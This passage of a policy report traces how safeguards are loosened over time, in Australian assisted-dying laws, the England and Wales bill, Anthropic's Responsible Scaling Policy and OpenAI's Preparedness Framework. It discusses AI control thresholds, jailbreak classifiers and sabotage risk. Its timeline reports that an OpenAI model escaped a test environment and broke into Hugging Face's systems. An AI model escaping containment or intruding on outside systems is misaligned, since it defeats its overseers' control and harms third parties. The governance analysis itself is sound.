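Jones, a bioethicist and critic of these laws, calls the sequence a "very clear example" of a slippery slope. He argues that a six-month limit is arbitrary and rests on precedent, so once one legislature breaks it, other limits are hard to defend. Victoria allowed 12 months for neurodegenerative disease. Excluding people who would die just as soon of something else then seemed unfair, and Queensland allowed 12 months for everyone. The next group whose exclusion seemed unfair was dying people whose doctors could not give a date, and the ACT dropped the limit. Eligibility to have someone else give the drug widened in a similar way, from patients who cannot take it themselves to anyone who would rather not.

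He supports this with a table of 21 safeguards, 19 of which were in Victoria's Act. The table shows 11 in New Zealand's law, 12 in Western Australia's, 10 in Tasmania's, 18 in South Australia's, 7 in Queensland's, 10 in New South Wales' and 1 in the ACT's. Every later law has fewer than Victoria's, but the six passed between 2019 and 2022 show almost no trend, so the steady decline depends on the first and last laws. Four of the 21 entries also overlap because they all concern the prognosis limit, and five protect objecting staff or institutions rather than patients.

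Jones also links weaker safeguards to more assisted deaths. Assisted deaths made up 0.3% of all deaths in Victoria's first year and 1.6% in Queensland's. But the figure was 1.0% in South Australia, which copied nearly all of Victoria's safeguards. That is more than three times Victoria's figure and close to Western Australia's 1.1%. Something other than the safeguards must explain much of the gap between Victoria and South Australia. Perhaps doctors and patients knew more about assisted dying by the time South Australia began.

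Jones has much stronger evidence on who administers the drug. Patients took it themselves in 84% of first-year cases in Victoria and 90% in South Australia, where a doctor can administer it only to patients who are physically unable to take it themselves. The share was between 18% and 40% in the four states that gave doctors more latitude, and under 7% in New Zealand, where patients choose freely. Victoria's share will probably fall sharply after April 2027. Jones suspects that some people who choose an injection would have gone on living if they had to take the drug themselves. That is possible, although others may find an injection easier.

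A slope, as van der Burg defines it, is a series of similar steps by the same actor, so the laws of eight different legislatures do not form one. Queensland's first law did not erode a Queensland safeguard either, because it replaced a total ban. But Victoria's parliament weakened its own rules when it amended its law. Those amendments look more like van der Burg's spiral, in which one actor responds to another. Victoria's law encouraged other states to legislate, and their looser terms then became the reason to change Victoria's.

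Assisted-dying laws rarely become more restrictive. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank that is neutral on legalisation, reviewed 15 jurisdictions and found none where eligibility had narrowed. The Northern Territory, which was outside that group, is Australia's one counterexample. It legalised assisted dying in 1995, and the federal parliament overturned the law in 1997.

### Safeguards as barriers

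White and colleagues argue for loosening the rules. In 2021 they interviewed 32 family caregivers and one patient about the experiences of 28 patients, and they also analysed reports from Victoria's review board. Doctors had found 24 of the patients eligible, and 22 of those had died by assisted dying. Of the other four, three died before their assessments were complete and one was found ineligible.

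Most of these patients got what they asked for, but many families said that getting into the system was very hard. Some people did not know that assisted dying was legal, and one family had to explain to the patient's doctor what to do. The ban on doctors raising the subject makes this worse, because patients who don't know the option exists cannot ask about it. White and colleagues therefore want the ban repealed. They also want to require objecting doctors to connect patients with someone who can help.

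The rules on doctors' qualifications can also restrict access. *Assisted dying*, an English physician's comparison of several laws, reports that about 300 doctors in Victoria were active in the scheme, roughly 1% of the medical workforce, and that coordinating one case could take up to 60 hours, much of it unpaid.

The interviews are good evidence that these barriers exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers recruited through social media and two groups that support assisted dying, so people who had never heard of the option were unlikely to take part. They also say they favour equitable access for eligible patients. More importantly, interviews with families who wanted an assisted death to go ahead cannot show whether the ban protected other people from pressure.

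Practitioners disagree about the ban. In *Health care providers' early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand*, one provider found it reassuring because it meant the decision came entirely from the patient. Others thought it unethical. One objected that clinicians are trusted under the law to detect coercion by families but not to avoid coercing patients themselves. Jones replies that doctors have more power than their patients and decide how to present the options. He adds that practitioners in Canada have often upset patients by bringing up assisted death first.

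Victoria's new rule is a reasonable compromise, since a doctor who raises assisted dying must also explain treatment and palliative care. But the government did not show that the old ban was unneeded, so the change counts as erosion under this report's definition. Researchers may be able to get better evidence by comparing how often patients report feeling pressured in Queensland and New South Wales, which never had the ban, and in Victoria before April 2027.

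### The bill for England and Wales

A safeguard can also change before a bill becomes law. Kim Leadbeater's bill for England and Wales, introduced in October 2024, required approval from two doctors and a High Court judge. She told the Commons that no other jurisdiction had "those layers of safeguarding" (Law Gazette), and MPs backed the bill in principle by 330 votes to 275. A committee of MPs then voted 15 to seven to remove the requirement for a judge's approval (*MPs vote to scrap High Court judge approval in assisted dying bill*). The justice ministry and senior judges had raised concerns about the effect on the courts (BBC, *MPs scrap judge sign-off in assisted dying bill*).

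MPs replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer or judge, a psychiatrist and a social worker. The Law Society (2025) described it as an administrative body with an investigative role, rather than a court. The panel would have had expertise in mental illness and family pressure that a judge lacks, but not a court's standing, so it is hard to call it stricter or laxer. It would still have been unusual, since only Spain sends every case to a panel, according to *Assisted Dying Bill* by Humanists UK, which supports legalisation. The timing is more troubling, because MPs had already voted for the bill in principle, and its sponsor had promoted the judge as a unique protection.

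The Commons passed the amended bill in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords, where members had proposed over 1,200 amendments. Lauren Edwards reintroduced it in June 2026. As the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains, supporters could use the Parliament Acts to override the Lords only if the text was essentially identical. That left MPs little room to add safeguards. They rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026)).

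### Outcome codes

The codes for Victoria include changes that its parliament has passed but that have not yet taken effect. Each of the other laws is compared with its own original terms, not with Victoria's.

| Safeguard | Original rule | Later position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria: two doctors assess the patient | Required | Same | Held |
| Victoria: government permit | Required, for a stated method | Required, covers either method | Held |
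| Victoria: prognosis | 6 months, or 12 if neurodegenerative | 12 months for all | Loosened |
| Victoria: staff may not raise the subject | Banned | Allowed in end-of-life discussions | Loosened |
| Victoria: experience of at least one doctor | 5 years after qualifying as a specialist or GP | 1 year | Loosened |
| Victoria: wait | 9 days | 5 days | Loosened |
| Victoria: residency | Citizen or permanent resident; 12 months in Victoria | Three years in Australia is enough; exemptions from the Victorian rule | Loosened |
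| Victoria: self-administration | Unless physically incapable | Patient's choice | Loosened |
| Victoria: relatives and beneficiaries as providers | No specific ban | Banned | Tightened |
| Other Australian laws and New Zealand's | As enacted | No amendments by November 2025 | Held |
| England and Wales: High Court approval | In the bill of 2024 | Panel instead; bill rejected in 2026 | Replaced before enactment |

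## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. Victoria's parliament, by contrast, left its assisted-dying law unamended for eight years. Most of Anthropic's revisions changed how the company tests its models or what it publishes about them. But version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, leaving a narrower duty to delay that depends on what competitors do.

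### The 2023 design

Version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each level required security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment measures against misuse. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls these requirements "if-then" commitments and says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

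This design created a duty to pause. If a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could not deploy it or train stronger ones. The company acknowledged at launch that this might mean a temporary halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

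The commitment had exceptions well before version 3.0. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly. The 2024 rewrite added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk.

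Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold increase allowed between tests, a model that passed one test should not have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next.

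### Early revisions

Anthropic replaced much of the testing system in version 2.0, in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the margin.

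Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. The company had tried that schedule, so its account is some evidence for the change, and it kept the fourfold compute trigger. Dropping the margin was the more serious loss. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure, which is probably true, but uncertainty about how close a model is to a threshold is normally a reason for a larger margin. After the change, the company had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, with no number to define that distance.

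Version 2.0 also removed a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for ASL-3. That ability would now prompt only more testing and faster preparation. However, the new version added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold when it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper threshold when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The same version dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. The change allowed Anthropic to reach ASL-3 without having worked out ASL-4, which it did within two months.

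Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the insider threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company reasoned that the weapons threat at this level comes from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats those safeguards) is more likely to cause this than a stolen copy of the model. The argument is reasonable, but it did not depend on new evidence, and Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. Because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before first applying it, it is hard to tell whether the company did so in order to pass.

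Even so, Anthropic followed the policy's main rule the first time it mattered. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards although it was not certain that its models had crossed the weapons threshold. It says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. It also reports that the costs to the company were reasonable.

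### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which described the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible".

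These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence other developers, which could leave the world less safe. The argument holds only if Anthropic reduces more risk by staying at the frontier than it adds by advancing it, which its critics dispute and which is hard to measure.

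The argument also concerned a future situation. In the latest version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The only binding threshold it had experienced was ASL-3, which it had met with an acceptable burden. Anthropic therefore gave up the protection because it expected a conflict, and it offered no evidence that the protection was unneeded. The change is erosion for that reason, even if the forecast was right.

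The impossibility argument depends on the collective action argument. A rule against training a model before it can be secured is meant to stop training when nobody can secure the model. Impossibility is therefore an objection to the rule only if stopping is unacceptable, and the case for that is the collective action argument.

Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have kept the promise and written ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply, but it says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, similarly argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in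 return.

### What replaced it

The policy now has two lists of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

The lists nearly match for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. They differ for automated AI research, where the industry list includes security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, controls that bind even a company's chief executive, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own list consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems check for threats, regular assessments of Claude's behaviour,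 and better internal testing for jailbreaks. The company could complete all of these useful measures without showing that its next model was safe to train.

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the duty to pause. It uses the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
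| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Most realistic cases fall between the first two rows. Suppose three companies are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, or too secretive for anyone to judge. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about every rival, so it would have no duty to delay. The industry looks roughly like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training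 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The two duties to delay also apply only to the AI research threshold. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would trigger better safeguards under Anthropic's own list, but Anthropic would not be committed to holding the model back until they worked.

In van der Burg's terms, the earlier policy was mainly vulnerable to a slope, in which one actor relaxes its own rule step by step. The new policy builds in the spiral, because a rival's carelessness is enough to release Anthropic from the duty. OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause, so each company's safeguards now depend partly on the other's. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this does not oblige it to pause.

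### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 created two new kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will grade itself against them and will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

The early record is fairly good. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks by January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. But the company picks goals it considers achievable, so reaching them shows progress but not that its safeguards are good enough for the models it has.

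Risk Reports are the stronger addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether its models have crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already just as risky, the report also needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company.

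These reports have already exposed problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post reviewing it, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap affecting its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The written ASL-3 rule had stayed the same while compliance slipped. Outsiders learned of this only because Anthropic reported it, and GovAI notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

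### Four more revisions in 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the AI research threshold. Version 3.0 had set it at compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which makes the threshold harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

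On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The policy now requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can request one at any time, so the change tightened the policy.

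The trust has less direct authority over the policy itself. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trust generally elects a majority of the directors. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Everyone involved except the trustees works for the company or has a financial interest in it, so this arrangement is a much weaker check than a legislature or a court.

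In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets it if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The threshold Anthropic added in 2025 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The two describe different threats, so neither is clearly stricter.

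Version 3.4, on 8 July, narrowed the AI research threshold again. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 without AI, but AI research tools keep the rate at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue.

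That is a sensible definition of runaway improvement. The timing of the change is less comfortable, because the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, one week later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", Mowshowitz notes that the definitions have gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. Still, if Anthropic wanted to delay reaching the threshold, the delay was short.

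### Reaching the AI research threshold

The first sign of trouble came on 10 February 2026, before version 3.0. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, which concerns entry-level researchers, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Under the rules at the time, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, so it provided much of the protection voluntarily.

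Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, which Anthropic could barely rule out crossing, and left only the more distant research threshold. A new category for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets covers some of the same risk, and Anthropic discusses that category in every Risk Report.

By August that threshold was close as well. Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's filings, METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant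 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's separate estimate for October put the pace of progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The threshold is well inside that range, so a single precise figure cannot settle whether progress has crossed it.

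Anthropic's position then changed within days. In a securities filing on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the report and the amended filing are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count either an observed or an expected doubling.

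Declaring the threshold early was the cautious choice. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But nobody outside the company can check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so it is unclear whether the policy alone would have led Anthropic to publish the determination this soon.

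### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's own list of measures, which covers security research, logging, behaviour assessments and jailbreak testing. The company also had to publish its progress on them in Risk Reports that outsiders review, but it was not obliged to stop. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

It is unclear from the text whether the duties to delay, and the rule that makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports, apply yet. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic concluded that its research programme had met the threshold, based on models it had yet to build. It could therefore argue that no existing model is highly capable and that these duties have not begun. The appendix on competitors also covers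 models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only when Anthropic has a clear lead.

Version 2.2 of the policy required at least ASL-4 security, meant to withstand theft by states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would have had to define and meet that standard or hold the model back. The old and new thresholds don't match exactly, because the old one applied to a single model and the new one can apply to a trend. But version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop at about this point unless the security was ready, and the new version does not.

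On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

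These steps weaken Anthropic's own case for version 3.0, since the company can evidently tolerate some delay while its rivals continue. They also support its claim that it would act without being forced to. Under version 2.2, the delay would have ended when the safeguards met the standard, whereas now Anthropic chooses when it ends. Amodei said that the company would extend the training delay if needed, but the policy does not define when an extension would be needed.

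### Was the commitment always revisable?

Anthropic has responded to the charge that it broke a promise by saying that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". The record partly supports this. The first version had a procedure for amendments, and the company published its changes. The exception that applies if competitors are careless dates from 2024, and the footnotes showed that the commitment was conditional.

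Critics can reply that the right to revise the policy's details does not include the right to drop its core commitment. Anthropic encouraged this reading when it made the testing rules more flexible in 2024 and described the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also said it wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function" on the company, which a rule can only do if people inside expect the company to follow it even when it conflicts with business interests.

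The critics have the better argument about the promise, although "broken" is not quite the right word, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment openly, explained why, and did so before any model had put the company in breach. People who had relied on the promise still lost it. Some may have joined Anthropic, or argued against regulation, because they believed the company would stop if it had to.

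The remaining commitment is closer to a statement of intent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 rule depended on whether particular safeguards were in place.

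### Outcome codes

Each rule is coded by comparing it with its first version. The ASL-3 deployment rule counts as held despite the classifier gap, because Anthropic kept the requirement and disclosed the lapse. The AI research threshold counts as loosened because the company removed the lower level and then narrowed the upper one.

| Rule | Original form | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
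| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | General commitment with an emergency exception, 2023 | Duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Loosened |
| ASL-3 deployment safeguards | Required at the weapons threshold | In force since May 2025; promise to maintain or improve them | Held |
| ASL-3 security against insiders | Excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders | Excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Loosened |
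| Safeguards above ASL-3 | To be defined, then required | Company goals, plus recommendations for the industry | Loosened |
| Defining the next level's tests in advance | Required | Dropped in 2025 | Loosened |
| Maximum testing interval | Three months | Six months from 2024; Risk Reports every three to six months since 2026 | Loosened |
| Sixfold safety margin in tests | Required | Dropped in 2024 | Loosened |
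| Autonomous replication | Triggered ASL-3 | Became a prompt for more testing in 2024 | Loosened |
| AI research threshold | Added in 2024, split into two levels in 2025 | One level, with a narrower definition | Loosened |
| Novel weapons threshold | Added in 2025 for state programmes | Rewritten around scarce specialists | Replaced |
| Public reporting on risk | Less comprehensive | Risk Reports every three to six months | Tightened |
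| Outside review | Not required | Required in some cases; the trust can request it | Tightened |
| Staff access to unredacted Risk Reports | All regular-clearance staff, early 2026 | At least 200 employees | Loosened |
| Approval of policy changes | Board, after consulting the trust | Same | Held |

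## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before any of its models had seriously tested it, but OpenAI's equivalent rule was still in force when a model called Astra approached the highest capability level in August 2026. OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework only once, in April 2025, and the new version still required it to halt development at that level. The company slowed its work on Astra, paid for expensive new controls and released the model 27 days after first warning that it might be at that level. Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on what "halt" meant and on records it has not published.

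### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each had four risk levels, from low to critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium would make attackers roughly twice as fast at key tasks, while one rated critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help.

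OpenAI planned to score each model twice with the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the second score, which it called the post-mitigation score, was medium or below, and could develop the model further only if that score was high or below.

Suppose a model can help anyone with introductory training in biology to make a known weapon, which gives it a high risk score. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests and tests it again. If the testers can extract only information that would help experts, the score drops to medium and OpenAI can release the model. If they can still get the same help as before, the score stays high, and OpenAI can keep developing the model but not release it.

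The limits also applied to models that OpenAI forecast would reach a given risk level. One of the framework's two example scenarios involved a model projected to become critical in cybersecurity within six months. In that scenario, OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards would lower its risk to high. An outside audit confirms this before the model reaches critical, if OpenAI can find qualified auditors. The Astra case was quite similar.

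OpenAI also promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, to have independent auditors check the scores, and to hold safety drills at least once a year. Staff who wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decisions, and the board could reverse them.

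### What version 2 changed

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described both limits as current policy in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. Two months later, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped them and removed the low and medium levels, on the grounds that these levels "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. This is an odd description of medium, which had been the ceiling for deployment. The ceiling partly survives, because "medium or below" means the same as "below High" and version 2 kept the High level. But a model with High capabilities no longer has to score below High with its safeguards in place.

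It needs a Safeguards Report instead, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and advises the chief executive.

OpenAI calls the old method of repeating the capability tests "flawed", and there is a good case for this. Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests mostly measures whether the testers found a way past the refusals. It can also miss protections outside the model, such as identity checks and bans on suspicious accounts, which a Safeguards Report can cover. But "sufficiently minimize" lacks the kind of written definition that let outsiders hold the company to "medium". The new rule is better designed but harder to enforce, so the old rule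 is coded below as replaced.

OpenAI replaced its deployment test at an awkward time, about two months before it was likely to need it. It wrote in version 2 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. By June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic similarly narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

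Version 2 also shortened the list of risks. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Persuasion did not meet these criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. In 2023 OpenAI had worried that a highly persuasive model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". A stolen election does not obviously count as severe under a definition based on deaths and economic damage, so persuasion failed to qualify partly because OpenAI had changed what it was measuring. The company now handles persuasion through its usage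 policies and investigations of misuse. These may work well, but they don't set a capability level at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold. It argued that nobody can fully evaluate nuclear risks without classified information, and that anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for material and equipment is some evidence that the lost protection mattered less than it seemed. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself, which had counted as critical in 2023, to a research category. Anthropic had downgraded the same ability six months earlier.

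Among the thresholds that remained, OpenAI made Critical harder to reach in biology and easier to reach in cybersecurity. In biology, it removed one of the three routes to Critical, which was helping anyone at all to make a known weapon. In cybersecurity, a model now had to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than succeed "across all software projects". This change mattered for Astra because OpenAI's main evidence that the model was Critical was its ability to exploit many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, the company could have argued that this fell short of "all".

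Most of the procedural promises became weaker. OpenAI "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. Outside evaluation now happens when the company thinks a release warrants it and an evaluator is available. Testing during training is required only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it. The framework also no longer requires a summary of the evidence for and against each amendment, which had been its closest thing to a safeguard against erosion.

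### The competitor clause

Version 2 added a clause on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that type of risk on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
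- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is stricter than Anthropic's current appendix on competitors in one important way, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place when it is uncertain about a rival, whereas Anthropic in that situation has no duty to delay.

But the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI could meet the third with very few safeguards if a rival has almost none. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, which OpenAI assesses itself and which permits the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

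Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already create. It could accept weaker safeguards for this reason without any public acknowledgement. Version 2 judges whether a model is dangerous in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021, but its baseline for judging whether safeguards are sufficient changes with competitors' models.

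OpenAI did not cite the clause in its posts about Astra's release. Its later *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits that all developers would share, which are better suited to a spiral in which each company reacts to the others.

### Astra reaches "Critical"

For all three tracked risks, version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards also had to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not the company planned a release. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

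The first model to reach this threshold did so in cybersecurity. The dates below come mainly from the August post on critical cyber capabilities and three later OpenAI posts from 2026: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Another OpenAI model escapes a test environment and breaks into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
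| After that incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and pauses work on the model that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will change the framework; its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
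| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

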